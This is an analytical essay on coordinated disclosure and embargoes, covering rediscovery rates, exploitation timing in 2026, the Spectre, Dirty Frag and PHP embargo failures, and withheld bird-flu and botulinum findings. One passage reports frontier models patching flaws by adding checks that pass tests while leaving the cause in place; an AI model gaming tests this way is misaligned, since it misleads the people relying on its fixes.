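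Anthropic's public list of findings includes a few possible examples of the increase in rediscovery that the company reports. VulnCheck noticed several flaws on the list that the maintainer seemed to have patched before Anthropic reported them. The security company AISLE had found an OpenSSL flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. This evidence suggests that r is higher than in 2017, but it doesn't show whether the increase is twofold or fiftyfold, and the choice between 30 and 90 days could depend on the size of the increase.

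### What publication does to vendors and attackers

The model takes the date of the fix as given, but a deadline can change it. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, a theoretical paper, a social planner such as CERT/CC chooses how long to keep a flaw secret, and the vendor responds by choosing when to patch. A shorter secrecy period can then speed up the patch but may also affect its quality.

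In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) used records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus to measure how disclosure affects patching speed. They estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects were quicker than companies. Vendors were slower to patch flaws that CERT/CC had not handled, perhaps because CERT/CC has better contacts and its analysis helps vendors.

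The 29-day finding is weaker than it looks because it depends on how well the statistical adjustment accounts for differences between flaws. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software engineering data, plotted how long flaws in the team's data from 2001 to 2003 stayed unpatched, and the raw curves did not fit the popular belief that public disclosure speeds up fixes. This doesn't refute the paper, since a raw comparison mixes different kinds of flaw. If finders tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fixed those first, private reporting would look faster than it is.

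Even if the estimate is right, faster patching does not by itself justify instant disclosure. A vendor might take 60 days to fix a secret flaw and 31 days to fix a public one. Under instant disclosure, every attacker can read about the flaw for 31 days before a patch exists. Under secrecy, users are exposed for 60 days, but only to someone who rediscovers the flaw. The chance of rediscovery in that time is 4%, assuming a constant rate based on Android's yearly figure. Unless that rate is far too low, getting the patch 29 days sooner does not make up for telling every attacker. The study supports setting a deadline, since the threat of publication can hurry a vendor without making the flaw public from the first day.

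Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, from the same group, set out in *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability* (2004) to test how publication and patches affect attacks as well as fixes. *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) reported that patching an already public flaw reduced attacks on it, while patching a secret flaw caused a spike in attacks that then gradually declined. Even without help from language models, attackers were apparently learning from patches or from the announcements that came with them.

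Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham (2015) compared full and limited disclosure in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*. Full disclosure led attacks to start earlier, spread faster and reach more of the potential targets, but it did not change their total volume. This is the best evidence that withholding details mainly shifts attacks to a later date. The shift can still reduce harm a great deal, because more machines are likely to be patched by the third month than in the first week. How much it helps depends on how many users have installed the fix by the time of an attack, which a count of attacks does not measure.

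The main source on attacks before publication is *Before We Knew It*, by Bilge and Dumitras, who worked at the antivirus company Symantec. They took malicious files that Symantec's software could recognise by the time of the study and searched older records, from customers who had agreed to share their data, to see when each file had first appeared on a customer's machine. If a file that exploited a flaw was there before the flaw became public, someone had been attacking in secret.

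Researchers found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure between 2008 and 2011. The secret attacks lasted 312 days on average, and Threatpost's *Zero-Day Attacks Thrive for Months Before Disclosure* gives a range of 19 days to 30 months. The summary in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013) notes that nobody had previously identified 11 of the 18 as zero-day attacks. After publication, the volume of attacks grew by up to 100,000 times, The Register (2012) reported.

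Both sides of the disclosure debate can use these numbers. The growth in attacks after publication supports delay, while the 312 days show that attackers can exploit a flaw for most of a year without users or vendors knowing. Neither number gives a value for the model. The 100,000-fold increase is the top of the range, and it counts attacks rather than harm. One secret attack on a ministry may do more damage than thousands of failed attacks on patched home computers. The 312 days apply only to flaws that attackers had already found, and the study can't show what share of all secret flaws those were.

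The method also missed any attack that Symantec never learned to recognise. An attacker who used a flaw against a handful of targets and then stopped might never appear in the data. More than half of the 18 went unnoticed until someone searched old records, which suggests that many others are still missing. This is the largest gap in the research on delay, because these attacks are the harm that waiting causes. Better records would narrow the gap but probably not close it, since careful attackers try not to leave any trace in them.

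### From patch to exploit in 2026

Silvanovich assumes that attackers can turn a patch into an exploit immediately, and Anand's time of half an hour is close to that. The data on actual attacks are more mixed.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026. Among flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. But the share exploited on or before the day of publication also fell, from 28.9% to 23.4%. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, roughly as many as before, even though far more flaws were published.

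A median of 80 days is much longer than half an hour, partly because the two figures measure different things. Anand measured how fast someone can build an exploit. VulnCheck measured how long it took for anyone to notice attackers using one, so the attacks may have started earlier. Some attackers also have no need to hurry if they know that many users will still be unpatched months later. It would be reckless for a user to rely on having 80 days to install an update. But the figure does suggest that a finder deciding when to publish details would be too pessimistic to assume that most attackers strike immediately.

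Google's threat analysts found a more worrying trend, according to Infosecurity Magazine's September article *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*. They counted an average of 18 newly exploited flaws a month in 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025. Zero-days rose only from eight a month to 11, though there were 22 in August. By subtraction, newly exploited flaws that were already public rose from about 2.5 a month to seven. Google suggested that AI tools which analyse patches and sample exploits might be helping attackers. Another possible cause is that the number of published flaws doubled between January and July, which gave attackers more to choose from. Google's count is much smaller than VulnCheck's, which was nearly 500 in six months, so the trends are comparable only within each source.

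In one case Google cited, an AI system found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software on its own. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of disclosure, and five more groups followed within a week.

Such cases are rare. VulnCheck could confirm attacks on only 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI help, or 1.3%, about the same as for other flaws. Publishing the other 98.7% has so far done no known harm, and delay brought little measurable benefit. If finders could tell in advance which flaws attackers would use, they could reserve long embargoes for those and publish the rest quickly.

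Models have not yet sped up fixing flaws as clearly as finding them. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tested whether ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could patch six serious and complex flaws. A patch counted as successful only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw and did not wrongly change how the software behaved. Both models had a low success rate. They often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that passed the tests but left the cause in place. Six hard flaws are not a representative sample, and the researchers still see a use for models under expert supervision. But if rediscovery rises while expert review stays slow, attackers gain more from AI than vendors do. The best deadline could then move in either direction, since more rediscovery is a reason to publish sooner, while a later fix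 is a reason to wait.

### Who gains from waiting

Vendors benefit most reliably from a delay because they can schedule the work and test the fix before customers ask about it. Users who install updates promptly also benefit if the patch comes out before the details.

Delay helps slow patchers less. In the invented example, a fifth of users were still unprotected on day 90, and for them delay only postpones the harm from publication unless they act first. Some own equipment that will never get an update, and they might gain more from an early warning that lets them disconnect it. A large organisation with its own security staff could often use the same warning to switch off the affected feature. Under an embargo, neither group gets that warning.

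Delay also leaves many users relying on secrecy alone, which protects them only until someone else finds the flaw. Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in open-source projects by 2 November and knew of patches for 629 of them, about 12%. Many of the reports were probably recent, so the patched share should rise.

If rediscovery is rare enough, one could argue for never telling users about a flaw. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2005), Eric Rescorla questioned whether finding and patching flaws did much good in the long run. At RAND's rate of 5.76% a year, a secret flaw would take almost 12 years to reach an even chance of rediscovery, and much of the software would be out of use by then. At Android's rate, it would take less than three years. Rescorla's doubt was easier to defend when searching for flaws required scarce experts, and it weakens as AI models make the search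 easier.

Delay does the most harm to people whom an attacker is already secretly targeting. A patch comes too late for them and may give them a false sense of security. When Citrix fixed two exploited flaws in its NetScaler products in September 2026, Charles Carmakal of the security company Mandiant told customers to check their systems for intruders before installing the update, because the patch might not remove an attacker who had already got in. Users won't know to make that check until someone tells them about the flaws.

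## Spectre, Meltdown and Dirty Frag: embargoes shared by many parties

An embargo can also fail without rediscovery, if someone who knows the secret lets it slip or outsiders notice the preparations for a fix. Both risks grow when many companies have to work on the same flaw, as they do for processors and operating systems.

### The processor embargo of 2017

Spectre and Meltdown are processor flaws that could let a malicious program read memory it should not be able to access. Researchers at Google, universities and private companies discovered them independently, according to SecurityWeek. Google's Project Zero told Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017 and set its usual 90-day disclosure deadline, according to a letter from Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported by MacRumors (2018).

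A 90-day embargo would have ended in September. Intel (2018) described the longer embargo in a letter to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Intel confirmed the flaws in June and July, and a core group of companies began to develop mitigations. After consulting them, Project Zero moved publication to 9 January 2018. Once the mitigations were far enough along, Intel briefed certain customers, including computer makers and cloud providers, so that they could test and install them. Intel gave these customers only the information they needed for this work and required them to keep it confidential until 9 January.

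Software could reduce the danger but not remove it. A modern processor saves time by starting work before checking whether a program needs the result or is allowed to have it. If the program doesn't need it or isn't allowed to have it, the processor discards the result, but some traces of the work remain. Software updates can't change the circuits of chips already sold. They can keep sensitive data further from untrusted programs, or stop the processor from working ahead at risky moments, but both slow the machine down. In January 2018 Microsoft expected slowdowns of less than 10% on recent PCs running Windows 10, and larger ones on older machines. Intel promised new hardware designs later that year, which would help only people who bought new chips.

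The companies published on 3 January, six days early. According to SecurityWeek, outside experts had worked out that operating-system developers were preparing patches for what looked like critical processor flaws. Intel said significant mitigations were already in place by then. The flaws had stayed secret for more than six months, and they came out at least partly because outsiders could see the work on the patches.

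### Who heard early

The House committee's leaders wrote to the chief executives of Intel, AMD, Arm, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which had all known about the flaws in advance. The leaders asked whether the secrecy was appropriate when so many other firms were "caught off guard", according to Packet Storm's *Lawmakers Not Happy Chip Flaws Were Kept From Industry*.

CERT/CC and US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, also learned of the flaws from the public disclosure on 3 January. ITPro's *Intel didn’t warn US-CERT of Meltdown and Spectre until hacks were public* reported that current and former US officials raised concerns about this. In late January there were also rumours that Intel had discussed the flaws during the embargo with Chinese firms closely connected to their government. Tom's Hardware's *Intel, AMD, Google Respond To US Government Meltdown/Spectre Inquiry*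 pointed out that Intel's letter did not name any such firms.

Intel said that before the leak it told only companies that could help protect users, and that it had planned to brief governments shortly before 9 January. Intel sells components, so its fixes reach most users through the companies that build computers or run data centres. By that standard, Intel had a reason to tell a Chinese computer maker early but no reason to tell US-CERT.

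The standard doesn't cover what else a recipient might do with the information. If a Chinese company had passed it on, Chinese intelligence could have used the flaws against American systems before American agencies knew about them. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the officials' concern was reasonable. Some governments have since required that certain flaws be reported to them. An AI treaty would create the same problem by design, because each party would share hazardous findings with its rivals.

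Intel also defended its decision not to warn operators of critical infrastructure. The flaws threaten only machines that run untrusted code, and industrial control systems generally don't. Intel argued that telling the operators would not have produced mitigations any sooner and would have made a leak more likely. This is a good argument against telling them in June, but a weaker one against telling them in the last week of the embargo, when they could have arranged staff and prepared to test an update that might slow their machines. Intel planned to brief governments before publication, which suggests that it thought short notice was safe enough.

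### Dirty Frag

The embargo on Dirty Frag lasted only hours. The flaw is in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and lets someone with limited access to a machine take full control of it. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim reported it privately to the kernel's maintainers on 30 April 2026, according to The Record. The maintainers had already been busy for about a day because the security company Theori had just published Copy Fail, a similar flaw it found with a one-hour AI scan.

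Kim agreed a five-day embargo with the Linux distributors, the organisations that package Linux for users, and planned to publish on 12 May. On 7 May someone else published a working exploit. Kim consulted the maintainers and, at their request, released his own write-up and exploit the same day. The Decoder reported that no distributor had a patch ready and that Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours. The major distributors then rushed to produce fixes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* (2026).

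Accounts differ on why the embargo failed. The Decoder attributed the failure to people who had independently discovered the same class of flaw. But SiCk, who wrote one of the exploits published that day, said in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (2026) that he had worked from the fix. Kernel developers had put the fix in a public code repository and had told only a closed group why it mattered. Another researcher then said publicly that the change looked like a fix for something resembling Copy Fail. SiCk said he had no contact with anyone inside the embargo and did not know about the 12 May date.

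SiCk had a reason to deny breaking the embargo, and he spoke only for his own exploit, which may not have been the one that ended it. But he identified the exact public change he used, and others can check it. Both explanations may be partly right. Copy Fail had shown others where to look, and Theori said its scans had found more flaws in the same area.

The remedy depends on which of the two explanations is correct. If several people had found the flaw on their own, five days of secrecy was already too long. If they learned about it from the fix, the kernel developers could have kept the embargo going by preparing the fix in private, or avoided the need for one by releasing the fix and the warning together. Fixing a flaw quietly in public used to work because few people had the time or skill to examine every change to the kernel, but a language model can now examine them all.

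### The distributors' 14-day limit

Linux distributors normally hear about flaws through two private mailing lists run by the security project Openwall. Members of the Linux list include Debian, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, according to Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*. The second list also includes a few related systems, such as FreeBSD. An embargo on either list can last at most 14 days from the first message, whether or not a fix exists.

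Most embargoes are shorter. Openwall counted 44 between January and July 2025, which lasted 7.2 days on average. In five of the seven months, at least one embargo exceeded the limit, usually by less than a day, and the longest lasted just over 20 days.

Two weeks would have been far too short to develop mitigations for Spectre. Alexander Peslyak, Openwall's founder, suggested that people who find a processor flaw notify the list once the publication date is set and about a week away. The fixes will probably exist by then. Tavis Ormandy of Google did this in 2023 with Zenbleed, a flaw in AMD processors, and Peslyak said that even two days' notice over a weekend was welcome. This approach gives distributors time to package a fix, though they have no say in its design.

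In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who handles vulnerability reports for several open-source projects, asked on Openwall's public mailing list whether embargoes still made sense. His projects were receiving a constant stream of reports of flaws found with language models. He was tempted to assume that others could easily find the same flaws, and to stop handling them in secret. He also worried that AI companies train their models on what users type, so a maintainer who asked a chatbot for help with a secret flaw might reveal it to other users.

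In *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Dahlman (2026) replied that training a large model takes much longer than 14 days. He thought the answer to Stanley's main question depended on how much the search had cost, because a flaw that a small model can find on a home computer is very different from one that took Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars of computing to find. He also argued that dropping the embargo would not get fixes out faster, and would interrupt maintainers by making them treat non-urgent flaws as emergencies.

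Others sided with Stanley. Jacob Bachmeyer said people should treat any flaw found by a language model as public knowledge, and Tarreau (2026) said he was increasingly doing so. By 20 May, some Linux kernel and DNS server maintainers seemed to agree (Coopersmith, 2026). The Perl language's security group, CPANSec, objected that immediate publication is unfair to volunteers, and thought opinion was moving towards a 14-day delay.

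Dahlman's distinction between easy and difficult discoveries is the most useful part of this exchange, because a single rule for all AI-found flaws would ignore it. But the distinction would be hard to apply, because a maintainer would have to trust the finder's account of how difficult the search was, and a difficult search may become easy within months.

### The cost of telling one more party

Suppose each party to an embargo independently has a 1% chance of leaking the secret. With 22 parties, the number of vendors CERT/CC notified about Howyar's program, the chance that nobody leaks it is about 80%. With 100 parties, it is about 37%.

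Each party given early notice can also protect its own users. Suppose a hosting company runs 2% of the websites affected by a flaw, and early notice would save each of its sites as much harm as a leak would cause each of the others. Telling the company is then worthwhile if its chance of leaking is below about 2%. For a company that hosts 0.1% of the sites, the threshold is about 0.1%. The smaller company therefore has to be about 20 times less likely to leak to justify the same notice, even though each of its customers is in just as much danger.

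Telling companies later reduces the risk of a leak. If the chance of a leak is the same every day, one week's notice before publication carries almost 90% less risk than 60 days' notice. Those who write the fix need most of that time, while those who only install it may need a few days. This is the reasoning behind telling more companies in stages, as Intel did. But it applies only to leaks by people, and keeping the group small would not have stopped anyone from reading the Dirty Frag fix in a public repository.

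### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI's October 2026 proposal turns this gradual widening into a standard procedure for critical flaws that affect many products at once. Help Net Security describes five stages, each of which brings in more people or gives them more to do.

| Stage | Who is involved | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maintainers, researchers and technical partners | Confirm the flaw, write a fix, and use AI models to look for ways around it |
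| 2 | Some affected organisations | Adapt the fix to older versions, test mitigations, prepare filters against attacks |
| 3 | Governments | Help coordinate the response |
| 4 | More distributors, service providers and operators | Prepare to install the fix |
| 5 | The public | Install the published fix, with guidance and continuing help |

The maintainers would apply OpenAI's three criteria for early access (protective role, time needed and ability to handle sensitive information) equally to comparable organisations. Some recipients would get only signs of attack to look for in their network logs, while others would get a working exploit.

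The participants would reconsider the timetable if attackers began using the flaw, details leaked, a public patch revealed it, or slow progress on the fix was putting users at risk. The Dirty Frag embargo would have met the public-patch condition before it began. OpenAI has not said how long an embargo should last or how to weigh the benefit of notifying many parties against the risk of leaks, and has asked maintainers and operators for their views.

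Governments join at the third stage, before many of the companies that have to install the fix. In the PHP case, government participants included the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and international partners. Bringing governments in at this stage avoids repeating the complaint about Spectre, but those left out could now make the same complaint about the United States.

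### How the PHP embargo broke

The PHP case that inspired the plan also showed how such an embargo can fail. The PHP Foundation had known about the underlying fault since 2024 but had found neither an exploit nor a fix, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). On 11 August 2026, Calif and OpenAI's researchers each found that the fault was exploitable. The fix required major changes to PHP's engine, and the group set the release for 22 October.

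On 20 October the identifying numbers of the two flaws began to spread online. One of the first people to post them was a self-employed consultant with no connection to the group. According to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, he later apologised and said that his contact had told him there was no embargo, and that her own contact had told her the same. The news had passed through at least two people before it reached him, and the instruction to keep it secret had got lost along the way.

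That evening the PHP project moved the release forward by a day, to 2 p.m. on 21 October (UTC). It did not release the fix immediately because distributors still needed time to package it. About half an hour later, Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit working. Calif deleted the video, but copies spread and helped others work out the attack, according to Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026). Amazon's decoy servers, which record attacks, began receiving exploit attempts about 12 hours before the release.

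Amazon had also recorded an attempt on 17 October, three days before the leak. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* says it is unclear how the attacker knew. Someone may have leaked the details earlier, or the attacker may have found the flaws independently. The magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* reported that the PHP team had reserved the right to release early if it saw evidence of attacks. This condition helps only if whoever sees an attack recognises it and tells the team, and Amazon published its finding only after the patch was out.

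The leak did help some people outside the embargo. Several French public bodies, the Dutch national cyber security centre and the University of Vienna took websites offline until they could install the patch. They needed to know only that a serious flaw existed and when the fix was coming, which supports Project Zero's practice of announcing that a report exists without revealing its contents. But a month later, more than half of the exposed servers were still unpatched, according to figures from the internet-scanning company Censys in Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026).

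Early knowledge was also valuable to the companies that had it. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* complained that some people with inside knowledge raced to break the news first. Akamai sells website protection and competes with some of the companies involved, but its description of the incentive is convincing. A security company that publishes first gets the attention, while other companies' customers bear most of the risk. The labels the industry uses to mark who may share what are not legally binding.

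The worst quarrel was over Chainguard, a company that supplies ready-built software. It had received the patch in advance and released fixed versions more than six hours before the agreed time. The PHP Foundation accused it of disregarding weeks of coordination and giving attackers a chance to study the fix before most users could get it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said he had consulted several researchers, released the fix to everyone, not just customers, and told the group immediately. Attackers were already trying exploits by then, so the early release probably did less damage than it would have a day earlier. But once details have started to leak, any member can argue that releasing early does little further harm, and users of the members who keep waiting are exposed for longest.

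## Bird flu and botulinum toxin: biology papers held back

A software embargo usually ends when the vendor releases a patch. Biologists who discover something dangerous about a virus or toxin have no vendor to tell, and the nearest equivalent to a patch may be a vaccine or drug that takes years to develop. Scientists and officials have still tried to delay publishing such findings, most prominently in disputes over bird flu in 2011 and 2012 and a botulinum toxin in 2013.

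### The request to remove the methods

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people, but by early 2012 it had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. It did not spread easily from person to person, and nobody knew whether it could evolve to do so. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid two teams to investigate, one led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo. Each produced an altered virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. Fouchier sent his paper to Science, and Kawaoka sent his to Nature.

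The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of independent experts, whether the papers were safe to publish. The first copies reached board members on 12 October 2011. On 21 November, after hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls, the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions and give the methods and data only to approved scientists and health officials. The board had never asked for such a restriction before, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, first published in Nature.

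*Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), from the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, reprints the official statements. Board members wrote that they had agreed unanimously because the harm from full publication would exceed the benefits. The government passed the request to the journals in December as non-binding advice. It also said it was working on a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need for them.

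By then part of the finding was public, because Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in September. On 20 January 2012 he, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in experiments of this kind, and the journals held the papers back. The pause eventually lasted a year, according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, a later study of biosecurity policy.

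### Why nobody could share the methods selectively

In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, including both team leaders, the journals' editors and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and redacted papers under tight security, then discussed who should receive the missing details, who would decide, how to send them safely and whether the recipients could keep them secret. The group could not see how to set up a system for sharing the details quickly, and concluded that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers.

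The group also doubted that redaction would hide much. Both teams had used well-known methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could probably work out the redacted details.

US law made selective sharing harder. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation for Dual-Use and Gain-of-Function Research of Concern* explains that under a 1985 presidential directive, the government could either classify fundamental research or leave it open. Classification was impractical because the teams had done the work in unclassified laboratories. Export controls were a possible way to restrict the details, but they also limited sharing with foreign scientists who needed them. In March, NIH director Francis Collins told the board that these controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up a selective system quickly.

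Many of the people who could use the details worked in the countries where the virus was circulating. If they knew which mutations to look for, they might notice a dangerous change in local birds early. Those countries also supplied the virus samples that flu research depends on. In 2011, after years of negotiation, WHO's member states had agreed that countries should share their samples and recipients should share the benefits. Ten days after the US government announced its request, WHO warned that the H5N1 research must not undermine this agreement.

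Fouchier and Kawaoka had received their samples before the negotiations began, so the countries' legal claim to the results was uncertain, but their political claim was stronger. Officials in countries such as Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, saw redaction as a decision to withhold the results from them. A government that can't see the results from samples it sends abroad has less reason to send more, and without them other countries would lose early warning of a pandemic.

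The Geneva group preferred full publication, but only after a plan for explaining the research to the public and a review of laboratory safety. It set no date for either. Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, and Anthony Fauci, whose NIH institute had funded the studies, did not support full publication, according to *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Peter Sandman, a risk-communication consultant, told CIDRAP that the result was partly predictable, because scientists dominated the meeting and WHO wanted to protect its agreement on samples.

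A selective system might have worked if someone had built it earlier. The board had recommended in 2007 that the government develop ways to restrict publication of sensitive research, but scientists resisted new procedures and the recommendation had little effect. When a new flaw arrives, Linux distributors already have a mailing list with known members and a time limit. Both the Geneva group and the board saw a need for something similar. More than a decade later, researchers on the Paraphrase Project, a study of AI-designed proteins, set up tiered access for their own findings. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, a recent set of proposals, still calls for shared redaction criteria and secure platforms with tiered access.

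### The board changes its mind

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. Its members voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The majority thought neither paper would enable anyone to do harm in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. New field data had also convinced them that knowing the mutations could help surveillance. The minority thought Fouchier's virus probably was as dangerous as the natural strain, and that readers could learn from his paper how to make it. They also doubted that the mutations would help much with surveillance, since the virus might evolve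 differently in nature, and health agencies could not spot a fast-spreading strain in time anyway.

The second vote is weaker evidence for full publication than it looks. In November the board could choose to publish the conclusions alone, but by March Collins had effectively ruled that out, so members had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Keim and several others said afterwards that they would still have preferred controlled access. David Relman, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, said he had too little time to assess new data presented at the meeting. Michael Osterholm, another member, complained that the organisers had chosen presentations that favoured publication. The NIH official in charge of the board disputed this.

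It was never clear who had the authority to end the delay. The board could only advise, and the NIH both managed the board and had funded the research. In April, Collins (2012) announced in his *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* that he and the US health secretary accepted the board's recommendations, and added that the Dutch government was conducting its own review of Fouchier's work. The journals made the final decision. Kawaoka's paper appeared in early May, about seven weeks later than planned, and Fouchier's followed.

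The delay led to a closer examination of the danger but produced no new vaccine or drug. Lincoln Daily News (2012) reported that Kawaoka's team had found evidence that existing vaccines would protect people against its virus, but that evidence came from the research itself. During the delay, Fouchier and Kawaoka explained that their viruses did not necessarily kill the ferrets, which some readers had not understood. The dispute also prompted a US policy, released on the first day of the March meeting, that requires agencies to look for dangerous projects among those they fund. Before that, reviewers might not see a project until its authors were ready to publish.

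The seven-week delay did little harm to the Kawaoka paper, though the year-long pause held up other work. The greater risk was to the exchange of virus samples, and the US government took that risk without having a way to deliver the details it had promised.

### A toxin with no known antitoxin

Botulinum toxin, the most poisonous substance known, has seven established types, A to G. Doctors treat poisoning with antitoxins, which contain antibodies that block particular types. In October 2013 Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health reported finding an eighth type in bacteria from a sick baby. The team called it type H and said that existing antitoxins could not neutralise it.

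The Journal of Infectious Diseases published the papers without the toxin's gene sequence, which it would normally have required. Its editors told the health reporter Helen Branswell that they would add the sequence once someone had developed an antitoxin, which is very close to waiting for a patch. In *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use research of concern*, Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013) wrote that they knew of no earlier case in which a life-science journal had redacted a paper for security reasons.

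An accompanying editorial said a government committee had reviewed and approved the submission. Korch (2014), in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, denied this on behalf of the US health department. Officials had spoken to Arnon but had not read the manuscripts or recommended withholding the sequence. Arnon decided to withhold it, with the editors' consent.

The officials wanted a live sample of the bacteria so that they could test stockpiled antitoxins and experimental vaccines. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014) used internal emails to show how long they waited. In September 2012 Michael Kurilla, who ran biodefence research at the NIH, wrote to Arnon that he was close to giving up on addressing what might be a serious gap in the country's defences.

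| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2011 | The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asks for the sample |
| May 2012 | Arnon meets federal agencies, which ask for it again |
| October 2013 | The journal publishes the papers without the sequence |
| January 2014 | The CDC receives the sample |
| December 2014 | Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publish the sequence |
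| June 2015 | The CDC and the University of Wisconsin publish their antitoxin tests |

Other laboratories also failed to get the sequence. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School asked for it several times and said that Arnon told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin. He wanted at least part of the sequence, because without it laboratories could not recognise patients poisoned by the new toxin. He also doubted that the sequence alone would help anyone make a weapon.

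Eric Johnson of the University of Wisconsin, who had studied these toxins for 30 years, questioned whether the toxin was a new type. In *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H*, Johnson (2014) pointed out that combinations of existing antitoxins had protected mice in Arnon's experiments, which suggested that the toxin was a hybrid of known types. He also asked whether anyone had checked that the antitoxins Arnon used were still effective. Johnson raised these doubts from the published papers and would have needed the sequence or the sample to settle them.

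The tests largely proved Johnson right. The toxin was a hybrid of types A and F, and an antitoxin already licensed in the United States blocked it completely in mice and in cell cultures. Susan Maslanka of the CDC, who led the study, told CIDRAP that the California team had used an older military product, which might have lost some of its strength, though she called this a guess. Arnon also had some reason for alarm. *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a later review, reports that existing antitoxins neutralise the hybrid much less efficiently than they do the standard types.

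### Whether secrecy delayed the test

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, a paper on knowledge that can cause harm, suggests that withholding the sequence may have increased the risk it was meant to reduce. The dates only partly support this. The CDC needed the live sample to run its test, and had been requesting it for about two years before the journal agreed to leave out the sequence. Arnon's reluctance to hand over the sample was the main cause of the delay.

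This caused a delay of at least a year and a half. Once the CDC had the sample, it took less than a year to get results good enough for the FDA to consult it and publish the sequence. If Arnon had handed over the sample at the May 2012 meeting and the work had gone at the same pace, the CDC would have had those results by about spring 2013. The journal could then have published the papers that October with the sequence, and without reporting that no antitoxin worked.

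Withholding the sequence probably did some harm. Robert Tauxe of the CDC told Connecticut Public (2014) that the part of the toxin the immune system recognises is very similar to the same part of type A. Anyone who had seen the sequence would have had good reason to try type A antitoxin first. Johnson told NPR that with the gene he could have produced the toxin in his own laboratory and studied it properly. But the CDC received the sample just three months after the papers came out, so the missing sequence can explain only a small part of the agency's wait.

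Publication may even have ended the wait. Private requests for the sample had failed since 2011, and it arrived soon after the papers had made the toxin famous, though the timing doesn't prove that publicity was the reason. Fouchier asked Branswell why the team had not waited for an antitoxin before publishing anything, and one of the journal's reviewers had advised waiting a year or two and then publishing everything. If the team had published nothing in the meantime, the sample might have stayed in California longer.

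Arnon was cautious partly because he believed that no treatment existed, and the reviewer who wanted to wait agreed that releasing the sequence immediately was too risky. Arnon also feared that the sequence would leak if he shared it. Anyone could request it under California's public records law, and he worried about hackers, so his team deleted sensitive emails and kept the sequence off its hard drives. The department later said that it rarely found anything of this kind, and that it could proceed carefully because there was no immediate threat.

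Unlike in CVD, the secrecy extended to the people who could have supplied the fix. Arnon told the federal agencies that the toxin existed but withheld what they needed to test a treatment. The journal's condition made this worse, because the sequence was to stay secret until a countermeasure existed, and Arnon, the one person who wanted it kept secret, also controlled the sample needed to look for a countermeasure.

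Neither Arnon nor the journal released the sequence. FDA scientists worked it out again and published it after the CDC told them that type A antitoxin seemed to work. The CDC's full results did not appear for another six months, so until then other scientists had to trust the agencies' judgment that release was safe. The delay kept the sequence out of the literature for 14 months, although doctors could already treat the toxin's effects.

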